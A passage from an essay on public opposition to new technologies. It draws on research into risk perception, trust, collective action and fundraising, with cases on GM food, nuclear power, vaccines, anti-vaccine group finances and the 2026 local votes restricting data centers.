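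Companies and regulators also need people to trust them, and Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to lose than to win. He asked 103 students how various news items about a nearby nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers, and the bad items lowered trust by more than the good ones raised it. One reason he gave is that an accident is a definite event, while safe operation is only a long period without one. He added that people find bad news more believable than good news, and that once they distrust a company, they avoid the contact that might change their minds.

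In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon tested whether people react more strongly to bad news about GM food than to good news. Their 396 British respondents did, but most British people already disliked GM food, so they might only have been favoring news that agreed with them. When the researchers separated people by their existing views, this explanation proved largely right. Supporters and opponents each gave more weight to news that suited their side, and only people in the middle still reacted more strongly to bad news.

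That makes the trust asymmetry narrower than Slovic claimed, but it still matters, because undecided people are the ones both sides are trying to reach. Sjöberg thinks trust matters less than this suggests, and estimates that it accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in perceived risk.

### When nobody sees the benefit

In all of these explanations, people see both a benefit and a risk, and something makes the risk seem larger. George Gaskell and his colleagues questioned whether most Europeans saw any benefit in GM food.

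The researchers had first run group discussions in ten countries. Participants rarely talked about risk as a probability of harm. They asked what GM food was for, when the shops were already full of food that tasted fine. They raised a similar objection to breeding pigs as organ donors for humans, asking whether it would be easier to persuade more people to carry donor cards. The same groups were generally positive about medical uses of biotechnology, which they could see would relieve pain or cure disease.

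To find out how common these views were, Gaskell and colleagues used a 1999 Eurobarometer survey, part of a regular series for the European Union, with about 1,000 respondents in each of 17 countries. It asked whether people agreed that GM food "will bring benefits to many people" and that it "poses no risk to future generations". It also asked whether GM food should be encouraged. Combining the answers gives four groups:

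| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Share of that group in favour of GM food |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, no benefit | 62% | 17% |
| Risk and benefit | 18% | 52% |
| Benefit, no risk | 14% | 81% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |

Seeing no risk in GM food did not by itself produce much support for it. Only about a quarter of the few people who saw neither a risk nor a benefit were willing to encourage it, compared with about half of those who saw both.

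The table allows a rough test of which belief matters more. Overall, 33 percent of these respondents supported GM food. Suppose a safety campaign had persuaded everyone that there was no risk, without changing anyone's mind about the benefits. If people then behaved like the groups in the table who saw no risk, support would have risen to 44 percent. If everyone had instead come to see a benefit, with beliefs about risk unchanged, support would have reached 58 percent. Perceived benefit also had the larger effect in Gaskell and colleagues' regression. In the version that allowed for trust, knowledge, education, gender and general optimism about technology, one step up the five-point benefit scale raised support by 0.26 points, and one step up the risk scale lowered it by 0.16.

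Gaskell and colleagues also found that risk mattered least to people who saw no benefit. Among people who strongly agreed that GM food had benefits, predicted support differed by about 0.7 points between those who saw the least risk and those who saw the most, compared with only about 0.3 among people who saw no benefits. They suggest that people who see no point in a product don't bother to weigh its dangers, but they are cautious about this explanation because they thought of it after seeing the data.

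The 62 percent is a share of people with definite opinions, not of all Europeans. Gaskell and colleagues left out neutral and "don't know" answers, so the four groups contain only 4,524 of the roughly 17,000 people surveyed. The wording is also a problem, because someone who thought GM food almost certainly safe could still reject the statement that it posed *no* risk, and would then be counted with people who were terrified of it. A measure that mixes the two will understate how much fear matters.

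The affect heuristic is a more serious problem for the argument. People may deny that GM food has benefits because they already dislike it, and campaigners may have caused that dislike by frightening them. If so, my two hypothetical campaigns are misleading, because nobody could change people's beliefs about risks and benefits separately.

Gaskell and colleagues reply by pointing to mobile phones. In the same years, people in many countries heard warnings that phones might damage the brain, especially in children, but bought more of them every year because they were useful. The comparison is helpful but, as the researchers admit, imperfect. Nobody has to use a mobile phone, whereas shoppers could not easily avoid unlabelled GM ingredients, and people dread hazards that others impose on them. The contrast with medicine has the same problem, since patients normally consent to treatment.

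Sjöberg's survey is a better check, because he distrusted much of the earlier research and used different questions. Risk mattered more in his data than in the Eurobarometer studies but still tended to matter less than benefits. His respondents rated GM food the worst of 18 technologies and thought it highly replaceable, and even the experts did not consider it irreplaceable. Yet he also reports that his earlier studies of other hazards repeatedly found risk more important than benefit. GM food may be unusual in offering so little to the people who eat it. The early crops mainly helped farmers, so shoppers who saw no personal benefit may have been right.

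Missing benefits can explain why European shoppers never campaigned for GM food. The explanation is weaker for the United States, where shoppers did not campaign for it either, even though 69 percent of people in the same survey series called GM food useful, compared with 46 percent in Europe. It is weakest for nuclear power. Many of the voters who sided with nuclear power in 1976 presumably valued the electricity, but few of them joined a group to say so.

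## Who organizes, and whether threats recruit better than promises

People can value a technology without joining a group to defend it, which takes money and free time. The economist Mancur Olson argued that most people will not give that money and time, even for something they badly want. His argument explains some campaigns about new technologies very well, but for others it predicts the opposite of what happened.

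### Olson's argument

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people in a large group will not necessarily act together to pursue a shared interest, because each member does better by free riding. Olson thought this would keep the group from acting even if everyone in it agreed on the goal and how to reach it. Social scientists had previously assumed that groups would pursue shared interests much as individuals pursue their own.

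Olson allowed for exceptions. A group can force people to pay, as a union does when it makes membership compulsory, or offer contributors something nobody else gets, such as a magazine or cheap insurance. He therefore thought that large lobbies got their members mainly in these ways, and that their political power was a by-product. Small groups can manage without either, because one member may have enough at stake to pay for part of the goal alone. The others then free ride on that member, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

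He also limited the theory to organizations with an economic purpose and said it was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic or religious ones. He accepted that altruistic people might act for a group's sake, but thought this usually made no practical difference. This limit matters a great deal here, because many people who campaign against a reactor or a vaccine believe they are protecting other people's children as well as their own.

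### Many small winners and a few large losers

A hypothetical project illustrates the argument. It would give 10 million people a benefit worth $20 a year each, perhaps through cheaper electricity, and cost 2,000 nearby households $5,000 a year each in noise, traffic and lost property value. The benefits total $200 million a year and the costs $10 million. If every beneficiary gave up $1 a year, they could compensate the households in full and keep $19 each.

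Joining a group on either side costs $50 a year in dues and time. Let *p* be the amount by which one person's joining raises her side's chance of winning. If she cares only about her own money, she should join when *p* times her stake is more than $50:

- for a beneficiary, *p* × $20 > $50, so *p* would have to exceed 2.5
- for a household, *p* × $5,000 > $50, so *p* must exceed 0.01

No beneficiary gains by joining, because she would pay $50 to get $20 even if her membership alone decided the outcome. But a household gains if its joining raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point.

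The result for beneficiaries depends on counting only one year. If a year's campaign settled the matter for thirty years, a beneficiary's stake would grow to $600, and she would gain by joining if that raised her side's chance of winning by more than about eight percentage points. The household would gain if joining raised its side's chance by more than a thirtieth of a percentage point. The household has 250 times as much at stake as the beneficiary, however long the period.

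Even so, Olson would expect most of the neighbours to stay at home. Suppose all 2,000 households joined and paid $50 each, and that this gave them an even chance of stopping the project. Each household's $50 would, on average, have added 0.025 of a percentage point to the chance of success, which is worth $1.25 to that household. Spending $100,000 for an even chance of saving $10 million a year would have been an excellent bet for the group, but each household would have done better to leave it to the others.

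The few people who start a local group, by contrast, may raise the chance of success a great deal by noticing the planning application, finding a lawyer and booking a hall. If an organizer has $5,000 at stake and the work costs her $500, she comes out ahead if it raises that chance by more than ten percentage points. A town needs perhaps a dozen such people, and it can find them among 2,000 households with that much at stake. It is much harder to find anyone among the 10 million beneficiaries who would come out ahead by doing the same work.

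The company behind the project has the most at stake. If it expects to make $30 million a year, a $1 million campaign pays for itself if it raises the chance of approval by more than about three percentage points. The company has nobody to free ride on, so it will spend the money. It will talk more about cheap electricity than about its profits, because voters care about electricity. The public therefore hears about the benefits mostly from firms, which it has the most reason to distrust.

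The example also makes organizing look too easy for the beneficiaries, because in it they know who they are. A drug awaiting approval may save people who are not yet ill, and a new power station may attract a factory whose future workers now live elsewhere. The people a vaccine helps never find out. If a vaccine prevents one death in every 10,000 children, it saves a hundred in a country with a million children, but no parent can tell whether their child is one of them. A parent whose child falls ill after the injection has a particular child to be angry for, even if the vaccine had nothing to do with the illness.

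### When the harm is spread thinly

The invented project fits the explanation because its losses fall on a few people and its benefits are spread across many. For many technologies the reverse is true. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the benefits of innovation as usually concrete, immediate and private, and its harms as "unanticipated, diffuse, delayed, and collective". A pesticide might save 2,000 farmers $5,000 a year each while costing 10 million people $20 a year each in poorer health. The sums are the same as in the invented project, but here the people who organize are the farmers who benefit, rather than the public.

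For technologies of this kind, Olson's argument predicts weak advocacy about risks. Parson connects the pattern with a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a British historian of science. When a technology is new, nobody knows its harms well enough to regulate it, and by the time the harms are clear, too many people depend on it. American regulators, for example, started to clean up car exhaust only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. Parson adds that advocates of controls often lose the first round or two and then win as an industry grows, because its harm becomes harder to dismiss as too small to matter.

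Olson's theory therefore fits San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, whose members live near a reactor, much better than it fits Greenpeace's campaign against GM crops. A shopper in Hamburg or Lyon had little personal stake in whether farmers planted GM maize. Yet national and international groups formed to oppose it, as they did with air pollution and pesticides, and people who had never seen the fields donated to them.

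In *Environmental Mobilization in the United States*, Mitchell tried to explain how such groups overcame the free-rider problem Olson described. Eleven national environmental organizations grew from 819,000 members in 1969 to 1,994,000 in 1983, and by 1985 the movement had almost 90 full-time lobbyists in Washington. Some of the growth came from direct mail, which let people join by just returning a cheque in a prepaid envelope. But campaigners on gun control, disarmament, civil liberties and poverty also asked for members, and did far worse. Mitchell concluded that environmental problems themselves must have helped the groups grow.

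Mitchell's explanation is that environmental damage is a collective bad, which individuals cannot avoid on their own. A person can buy a better telephone but not cleaner air for one house. Some damage is also irreversible, such as the loss of a valley to building, and people believed that some, such as a reactor explosion, could be catastrophic. Mitchell thought that fear of losing environmental quality was an especially strong motive, in line with loss aversion. He tested this by using three surveys from 1978 and 1980 to see whether members of environmental groups were more likely than other people to expect the environment to get worse. All four of his comparisons supported the idea, although he conceded that none of the surveys was entirely suitable. Members may also have become more pessimistic from reading what their groups sent them.

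Mitchell's account is less convincing for two reasons. First, unavoidable harm gives people a reason to want someone to act, but it does not remove the temptation to free ride. Second, nuclear war is more catastrophic than anything on the environmental list and at least as hard to avoid. If those qualities attracted members, disarmament groups should have been the most successful, but Mitchell counts them among the less successful.

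The membership figures count many people more than once, and Mitchell says only that there were more than one million separate supporters. Even the higher figure of almost two million was less than one percent of the American population in 1983. Olson's theory holds for the other 99 percent, including the many who cared about the environment but gave nothing. But one percent of a large country is enough to pay for a powerful lobby, which is a problem for his theory. Differences in willingness to join that are far too small to notice in an opinion poll can therefore decide which side has an organization.

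A threat might produce such a difference. In *The Political Economy of Group Membership*, John Mark Hansen (1985) studied how membership changed over time in the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and the Home Builders. He found that people do respond to collective benefits, a motive Olson thought too weak, when times are threatening. Farmers and home builders aren't risk advocates, so the finding suggests that a threat can help producers' groups recruit, as well as groups that warn about risks. That fits the history of Mothers for Nuclear. But membership totals from three organizations aren't enough to separate the effect of a threat from the effects of other changes in the same years.

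Jack Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, answered Olson differently, by pointing to outside patrons who pay to start and sustain groups. A patron can fund staff and recruitment letters, but people still have to respond to the letters, and researchers have directly tested whether threats draw more responses than promises.

### The abortion-rights letters

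The closest test comes from abortion politics rather than new technology. Miller and Krosnick (2004), in *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, worked with the Ohio branch of NARAL, an abortion-rights organization, to send fundraising letters to 9,000 women. All were registered Democrats who did not belong to NARAL but lived in six postal districts where it had many members. Each woman received one of three letters, chosen at random.

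The threat letter said powerful members of Congress were working to restrict abortion, for example by banning it except when pregnancy endangered the woman's life. The opportunity letter said powerful members of Congress were working to make abortion easier to obtain, for example by ending waiting periods. The neutral letter mentioned neither effort. All three letters asked for money and enclosed a postcard to President Clinton for the recipient to sign and return to NARAL, which would deliver it.

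The post office returned 1,322 letters, leaving 7,678 that presumably arrived.

| Letter | Delivered | People who gave money | Postcards returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2,589 | 6 | 28 |
| Threat | 2,530 | 11 | 23 |
| Opportunity | 2,559 | 10 | 39 |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increased donations but not postcards, and that opportunity increased postcards but not donations. Other researchers have cited the study as evidence that threats mobilize people, but the donation finding is based on only 27 donors. The threat letter beat the neutral one by five donors and the opportunity letter by one.

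Chance could easily produce differences of this size. If the letters had no effect, each of the 17 people who gave after a neutral or threat letter would have been about equally likely to have received either. The chance that at least 11 of them had the threat letter would then be about 17 percent, the same as the chance of at least 11 heads in 17 coin tosses. Miller and Krosnick used a more elaborate method, but they also accepted weaker evidence than most researchers do. They counted a result as significant if chance would produce one at least as large, in the expected direction, less than 10 percent of the time. The usual limit is 5 percent, counting differences in both directions.

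If the true response rates were the ones they observed, the researchers would have needed more than 12,000 delivered letters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the threat and neutral letters at the usual level of statistical significance. That is about five times as many as they had.

The strongest contrast in the table, 39 postcards against 23, favours the promise. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the result is only suggestive. Miller and Krosnick had predicted that the threat letter would bring in more postcards. They later explained the result by suggesting that people facing a hostile Congress want a lobby to fight for them, while people with allies in Congress see more use in encouraging a sympathetic president. That may be true, but they did not design the experiment to test it.

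The "neutral" letter may also have weakened the comparison. It opened by warning that safe abortions were harder to obtain than at any time since *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that made abortion a constitutional right, so every recipient read something alarming. NARAL had probably written to many of these women before without success, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade or tired of warnings, which Miller and Krosnick call "threat fatigue." They suggest that threats may attract new members early in a campaign but fail to keep them active later.

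Earlier surveys about the environment and gun control gave the researchers better reason than these letters to expect threats to work. In those surveys, which they conducted with two colleagues, people who saw a threat of unwelcome policy were more likely to donate, while seeing an opportunity made no reliable difference. One proposed explanation for the lack of response to opportunities is that people relax when they hear that powerful allies are already at work. If so, government support for a technology would discourage its admirers from organizing, which matches the early histories of nuclear power and vaccination. But the surveys relied on what people said they had given or would be willing to give, and the researchers mailed the letters partly to find out what people actually did.

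### Persuading people and getting them to act

Climate change is closer to the diffuse and delayed harms that Parson describes, and there the evidence that threats recruit better than promises is weaker still. In *Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism*, Levine and Kline (2019) used field and survey experiments to compare arguments about losses with arguments about gains. They found that arguments about losses could mobilize fewer people even when they were more persuasive.

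Levine and Kline's experiments suggest that a warning can worry people without getting them to a meeting. This matters for any explanation based on fear, because most psychological research on risk measures what people think of a hazard, not whether they organize against it. The experiments covered a single issue, on which people had been hearing warnings for decades, so the result may be another case of fatigue. It still rules out the claim that talking about losses always recruits better.

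Economists have studied a related question with games played for real money. For *Warm-Glow Versus Cold-Prickle*, James Andreoni (1995) put people in groups of five and gave each person tokens to divide between a private investment, which paid only the investor, and a shared one, which paid the whole group. The group earned most if everyone chose the shared investment, but each person earned most by investing privately and free riding on the others. Some participants read that investing in the shared fund would benefit the other players, while others read that investing privately would harm the other players. The payoffs were identical, so anyone who cared only about money, whether their own or the group's, should have chosen the same way under either description.

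In Andreoni's experiment, people who read about doing good put about a third of their tokens into the shared investment on average, while those who read about avoiding harm put in about a sixth. He proposed that people enjoy helping others more than they dislike hurting them. On this evidence, an appeal to create a good should work better than an appeal to prevent a bad.

But in Andreoni's game, the players' own choices caused the harm. They were in the position of a driver asked to leave the car at home. Risk advocates usually ask people to stop a company or a government from hurting *them*, and people may be much more willing to join out of anger at someone else than out of guilt. The game also had no organizers, no opponents and no sense that something was about to change. It is good evidence that bad outcomes don't generally make people cooperate, but it doesn't show much about who would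 join a campaign against a reactor.

None of these experiments invited people to join a group for or against a new technology, so they don't show whether threats recruit better in disputes over technology. They do make it unlikely that threats have a large advantage everywhere. Olson's argument about stakes has more support, at least for local disputes, and it was recently tested very publicly.

### Data centers on the ballot

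On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. They favoured tighter limits in 40 of them, according to the election tracker Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Redbud, a consulting firm, counted 45 measures and also found only one exception (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*).

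Ohio held 21 of the votes and Illinois held seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The measures varied widely in strength. Voters approved five complete bans and 12 partial ones, some of which applied only to data centers using more than 25 megawatts. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) lists six-month pauses in three places in Maine and two Illinois measures that only expressed opposition. A community in Nevada rejected a proposal to allow data centers in one area.

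Earlier votes that year had gone the same way. In April, Port Washington, a Wisconsin city of about 12,000 people, passed what appears to have been the country's first anti-data-center referendum by roughly two to one (Katzenberger, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, 2026). In June, 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a ban that stopped at least one project nearly ready for construction (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026).

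The people who organized these campaigns were mostly those Olson would have expected to organize. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots movement, supported ten cities and villages that proposed charter amendments against very large data centers, and all ten passed. Before the Port Washington vote, the Data Center Coalition, which represents technology companies and developers, spoke for the industry. Its state policy director warned of consequences for the economy and national security, as Katzenberger reported in an earlier article, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*. The economic and security benefits are spread across the whole country, so a resident of Port Washington would get almost none of them by accepting a data center next door. People who use AI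 are in an even weaker position to organize, because they live everywhere and would hardly notice if a company built its next data center in a different town.

Some benefits are local too, such as construction jobs and property tax revenue, but residents had to weigh them against noise, demand for water and electricity, and the loss of land. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voters also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

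The nuclear initiatives of 1976 failed, but in 2026 voters in town after town approved new restrictions on data centers. Perhaps the biggest difference is who was voting. The nuclear measures were statewide, so most voters used the electricity and lived far from any reactor, while the data-center measures were local, so the voters would have to live near the buildings. If people voted in their own interest, the invented project above would win a statewide vote by millions to a few thousand but lose a vote confined to the neighbourhood.

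That explanation is probably incomplete, because opposition to data centers was not confined to towns with a project. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building more, so a statewide measure might well have passed there. Residents worried about pressure on the electricity grid, which can affect people many miles away. In an NBC News exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their own community, compared with only about three in ten in a Politico poll that spring. The two polls may have differed in wording and in whom they asked, so the gap between them does not measure how quickly opinion changed, but it is a reason not to treat the November result as fixed.

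The 40 victories also overstate the movement's general strength. Residents are most likely to collect signatures where they expect to win, and CP&DR noted in June that protests against data centers rarely succeeded elsewhere. Voting takes much less effort than organizing, so a landslide shows what residents wanted but not how many of them would have worked for it. The votes also may not have been about AI itself, since a noisy building is just as unpleasant whatever its computers are used for.

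The one exception was Harwood, a town of fewer than 1,000 people in North Dakota. Its residents first heard about a large data center about three weeks before construction began in September 2025, according to Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived there for nearly 20 years. The mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer, Applied Digital, in July. Swartz and other residents formed a group called Voices of Harwood after a council meeting at which he says officials did not let him speak. By January, they had drafted a town charter amendment that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the council approved any large industrial project.

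Voters rejected the amendment by 325 to 105. With so few voters, Swartz had about as good a chance of affecting the outcome as any organizer could hope for, and he still lost. But the amendment would not have applied to the data center already under construction, so it offered no immediate benefit to residents who hated the noise. Residents who had accepted the project had no reason to fear the amendment's defeat.

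*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that a coalition of Harwood residents joined the regional chamber of commerce in paying for mailers against the amendment. This is about as close as the November votes came to citizens organizing on the industry's side, although it is hard to know how the residents and the chamber divided the work. The promises of jobs and economic growth came from Applied Digital. The mayor also opposed the amendment, but he too warned voters about a loss, arguing that the new reviews could apply to other businesses and would be a financial burden on such a small city.

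## Where campaign groups get their money

The campaigners in Harwood needed only enough money for one small-town vote. A group that campaigns for years has to keep paying staff and lawyers, and its opponents often say it issues warnings to raise money. Warnings do attract several kinds of income better than promises do. But the tax returns of two leading American anti-vaccine groups suggest that they received most of their money after people were already alarmed.

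### What each source of money rewards

According to Mitchell, the big American environmental groups got most of their money from members' gifts. He saw obstacles to raising money this way, since people are tempted to free ride, doubt that one small gift matters, and doubt that the group can win. He thought news coverage of past victories had helped ease the doubt about winning.

Raising small gifts by post is expensive. Suppose a letter costs 50 cents to send and 0.43 percent of recipients give, the rate for NARAL's threat letter. Ten thousand letters then cost $5,000 and bring in 43 gifts, worth $2,150 at $50 each. The group breaks even only when the average new donor has given two or three times, so postal fundraising favours causes that will still look urgent next year. Supporters of a power station have little reason to renew once it has opened, but its opponents still see it as a hazard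 for as long as it runs. Appeals by email or video cost almost nothing per person, so a group can make money from a far lower response rate. It can also send them on the day alarming news breaks.

Small donors do sometimes pay for benefits. Millions of Americans gave to the March of Dimes, which funded the research behind the first polio vaccine, though presumably they gave because they feared polio.

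A rich patron can start a group before it has any public following. In 2017 the foundation of Bernard and Lisa Selz, a New York couple, gave just over $1 million to the Informed Consent Action Network (ICAN), an anti-vaccine group run by the television producer Del Bigtree. ICAN's total revenue that year was $1.4 million, according to the Daily Herald. Such patrons fund whatever they believe in, so they don't generally favour groups that warn of risks over groups that promote benefits.

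Large foundations also spend little on campaigning for the benefits of new technologies. The Gates Foundation has spent billions of dollars on vaccines, mostly to develop and deliver them, and much less on citizens' groups that demand them. Donors who want more vaccination can pay for vaccines directly, while those who want less have little to fund except advocacy.

Government grants go to causes that officials already favour. In *The costly benefits of opposing agricultural biotechnology*, Apel (2010), a critic of GM opponents, estimated that European governments earmarked about €790 million in 2006 for Friends of the Earth and its member, affiliate and partner groups. Some members of the European Parliament complained that governments were paying groups to lobby them. The figure is a poor measure of funding for campaigns against GM crops, because it covers so many groups and Apel does not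 separate their work by subject. He also reports that the European Commission gave the network's international headquarters about €520,000 that year, less than a thousandth of the total.

Children's Health Defense, the group that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. used to lead, earns little from sales. Its royalties were $971,000 in 2022, about 4 percent of its revenue, and it made only $11,000 from selling goods in 2024. It charged $125 a ticket for a Washington conference with Kennedy as the main speaker (*RFK Jr. to Headline Children’s Health Defense Conference in D.C*, 2026). Other sellers may gain more from the cause. The New Republic's *My Weekend With the Anti-Vaxxers* describes vendors of supplements, nasal sprays and devices against electromagnetic radiation around the ballroom at one of the group's conferences. *Joe Mercola's Maze Of Vaccine Denying Organizations* (Campbell, 2019) cites such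 business ties to dispute the movement's image as grassroots outsiders. Mercola sells health products, and his company helped pay for California's GM labelling campaign.

Lawsuits attract money by giving donors something definite to pay for. Michigan Public (2024), citing NBC News, reported that Children's Health Defense received two gifts of $100,000 each in 2023, one for a case against the US Food and Drug Administration and one to defend a doctor whom Maine's medical board had suspended. The gifts made up only 1.3 percent of that year's contributions, although publicity about the cases may have brought in more. Litigation favours warnings in one respect, because courts can compensate people injured by a product but hardly ever compensate people who fell ill because a product was unavailable.

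### Two anti-vaccine groups before and after Covid-19

American charities file yearly tax returns, so we can check whether money came before or after public alarm. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from ProPublica's *Childrens Health Defense* and *Informed Consent Action Network*, which go up to 2024.

| Year | Children's Health Defense: revenue | Spending | ICAN: revenue | Spending |
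|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2018 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 2019 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2020 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 2021 | 16.0 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 8.8 |
| 2022 | 23.5 | 14.5 | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| 2023 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 23.2 | 16.9 |
| 2024 | 15.2 | 15.9 | 15.3 | 19.4 |

The two groups together took in $6.4 million in 2019, the last year before the pandemic, and $39.4 million in 2023. The total fell to $30.6 million in 2024, still almost five times the 2019 figure. Nearly all of the money came from contributions, but the returns list small gifts and large foundation grants under that same heading, so they don't show how much came from small donors.

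The growth began before Covid-19. Combined revenue tripled between 2017 and 2019, and Children's Health Defense grew by a larger percentage in 2019, when measles outbreaks had put vaccines in the news, than in any later year. If combined revenue had kept tripling every two years, it would have reached about $33 million in 2022, close to the actual $37 million. Small organizations rarely grow that fast for long, so the pandemic probably accounts for much of the later increase, but some of it might have happened anyway.

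The Children's Health Defense website had 119,000 visits in November 2019 and about 3 million in November 2021, after a peak of nearly 4.7 million that August, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by infonews.ca. Monthly visits therefore rose about 25-fold while yearly revenue rose about fivefold, and revenue did not peak until 2022. The group also worked to enlarge its audience by expanding its newsletter and launching an internet television channel, according to the Los Angeles Times (2021), which carried the same investigation. The group therefore created some of the alarm that brought in donations.

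Children's Health Defense received money faster than it could spend it, saving 43 percent of its revenue in 2021 and 39 percent in 2022. Its spending in each year from 2022 to 2024 was close to its revenue the year before, as one would expect of a group that hires staff after the donations come in. If money had created the alarm, one would instead expect large budgets first and large audiences afterwards.

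Higher spending did not prevent donations from falling, either. Children's Health Defense spent a third more in 2023 than in 2022 but took in 31 percent less. In 2024, ICAN's spending rose 15 percent while its revenue fell 34 percent.

These falls may have other causes. Kennedy left Children's Health Defense in 2023 to run for president, and his fame had been one of its main assets. ICAN's record revenue that year is harder to explain by public alarm, because it rose 74 percent after the worst of the pandemic was over. Some of Kennedy's donors may have switched to ICAN, or a few people may have made very large gifts. The public figures don't identify donors, so they can't confirm either explanation.

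The growth of new groups supports the idea that funding rises in response to public alarm. *Windfalls for COVID Misinfo Groups* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2025) cites a Washington Post finding that two organizations formed during the pandemic went from $1 million in combined revenue in 2020 to more than $21 million in 2022. Neither had a large budget beforehand that it could have used to create demand. Older groups had the advantage of being prepared. The law professor Dorit Reiss told Michigan Public that such groups have "a readymade set of claims" that look more credible once people start searching for them.

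ICAN's history suggests that patrons mattered first and public alarm later. The Selzes paid for most of its early work, which kept the group going until a much larger audience wanted its message. After 2020 ICAN lost most of its money from very large donors, according to Daily Kos, a partisan news site summarizing another reporter's research, and Bigtree began asking viewers for contributions throughout his videos.

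Money may still prolong warnings even when it no longer prompts them. Children's Health Defense paid $293,000 in salaries to staff below executive level in 2020 and $6.3 million in 2024. Those jobs depend on continued donations, which gives the group a reason to keep finding hazards. Kennedy earned $510,515 from the group in 2022, though he had told an interviewer the year before that he had "the opposite of a profit motive" and had probably lost 80 percent of his income. His statement could still be true, and his pay doesn't show that he was insincere.

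Some of the movement's money may now be going to MAHA Action, a group that promotes Kennedy's agenda as health secretary. It took in $7.7 million in the second half of 2025, about half of what Children's Health Defense received in all of 2024. Raw Story's *'Got scammed'* (2026) reports that MAHA Action's tax return listed no donations. The group recorded almost all the money as income from its own programs, mostly "website development and public outreach", so outsiders can't tell who paid. It gave only $66,200 to four other groups, including Children's Health Defense, and some anti-vaccine activists accused it of cheating its donors.

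### When a company already pays

Covid-19 also frightened people who wanted a vaccine, and there were far more of them. They had little reason to give money to a pro-vaccine group, because governments had already ordered the doses and were offering them free. Pro-vaccine groups do exist, including Vaccinate Your Family and the parent-led Voices for Vaccines. The tax returns of two anti-vaccine groups can't show whether pro-vaccine groups raise less than their opponents. A fair comparison would also have to exclude any grants from governments and manufacturers, since those don't measure how many citizens will pay to promote vaccination.

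Company spending discourages donors in the same way. If a manufacturer is spending $10 million to promote a product, someone who gives $50 to an independent group promoting it adds only one part in 200,000 to that spending. That donor might reasonably choose another cause. People who fear the product have no manufacturer funding their side, so $50 makes a larger difference there.

The independent group's $50 could be worth more than the company's, because people are more likely to believe someone with nothing to sell. But the group keeps that advantage only if it refuses the company's money, which is usually the easiest to get. Mothers for Nuclear, for example, has had to deny being an industry front. A group that warns about a product faces this choice less often, because the product's maker will not offer to fund it, though a competitor might.

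Scientists who defend a technology have the same problem. Twelve days before California voted on GM labels in 2012, the board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that GM crops posed no greater risk than conventionally bred ones. In *GMO Science For Sale*, Ruskin objected that the board's chair, the plant scientist Nina Fedoroff, had spent five years on a biotechnology company's scientific advisory board and had endorsed a statement by the campaign against labels. Her ties gave opponents a reason to dismiss the board's statement without discussing the evidence, though they did not make the board wrong about the crops.

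### The $850.9 million claim

Defenders of GM crops make a similar accusation against the crops' opponents. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Anti-GMO Advocacy Funding Tracker* adds up donations to groups that opposed GM crops between 2012 and 2016, and concludes that these groups far outspent the biotechnology industry. *Year-Long Investigation Refutes Myth of 'Grassroots' Anti-GMO Activism* (English, 2020) gives the total as $850,922,324. The Genetic Literacy Project's own article overstated it a thousandfold, giving it as "$851b" and calling it nearly a trillion dollars.

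Even the correct total does not measure campaigning against GM crops, because the compilers used tax records and annual reports to count gifts to whole organizations. Some of these, such as the Organic Consumers Association, worked largely against GM products, but the Genetic Literacy Project acknowledges that for others the subject was "just a part of their portfolio". The Sierra Club Foundation received more than $100 million, about 12 percent of the total. Of that, $41 million came from the Bloomberg family's foundation. Most of this money probably had nothing to do with crops, since the Bloomberg foundation was then a major funder of the Sierra Club's campaign to close coal-fired power stations.

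Apel used Greenpeace International's spending to guess that about 16 percent of environmental funds went to opposing crop biotechnology. Applying that share to the tracker's total gives a rough estimate of $136 million over the five years, or $27 million a year. The true figure could be well above or below this, because Greenpeace campaigned much harder against GM crops than the Sierra Club did, while a few groups in the tracker worked on little else. In the same five years, companies and their allies raised about $65 million to defeat two labelling measures, in California and Oregon.

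These estimates also depend heavily on which groups are counted. Apel put the income of American organizations with any anti-GM campaign at about $600 million a year, more than three times the tracker's average of $170 million. Both figures cover whole organizations, not just their anti-GM work, and come from people who wanted to show that the opposition was rich.

The comparison with industry is also lopsided. The Genetic Literacy Project compares the charities' total donations with only what biotechnology companies spend on lobbying and publicity. English defends this by quoting the project's explanation that companies spend most of their money on developing products. That may be true, but environmental groups also spend much of their money on things other than lobbying and publicity, so the comparison overstates their advocacy spending relative to the companies'.

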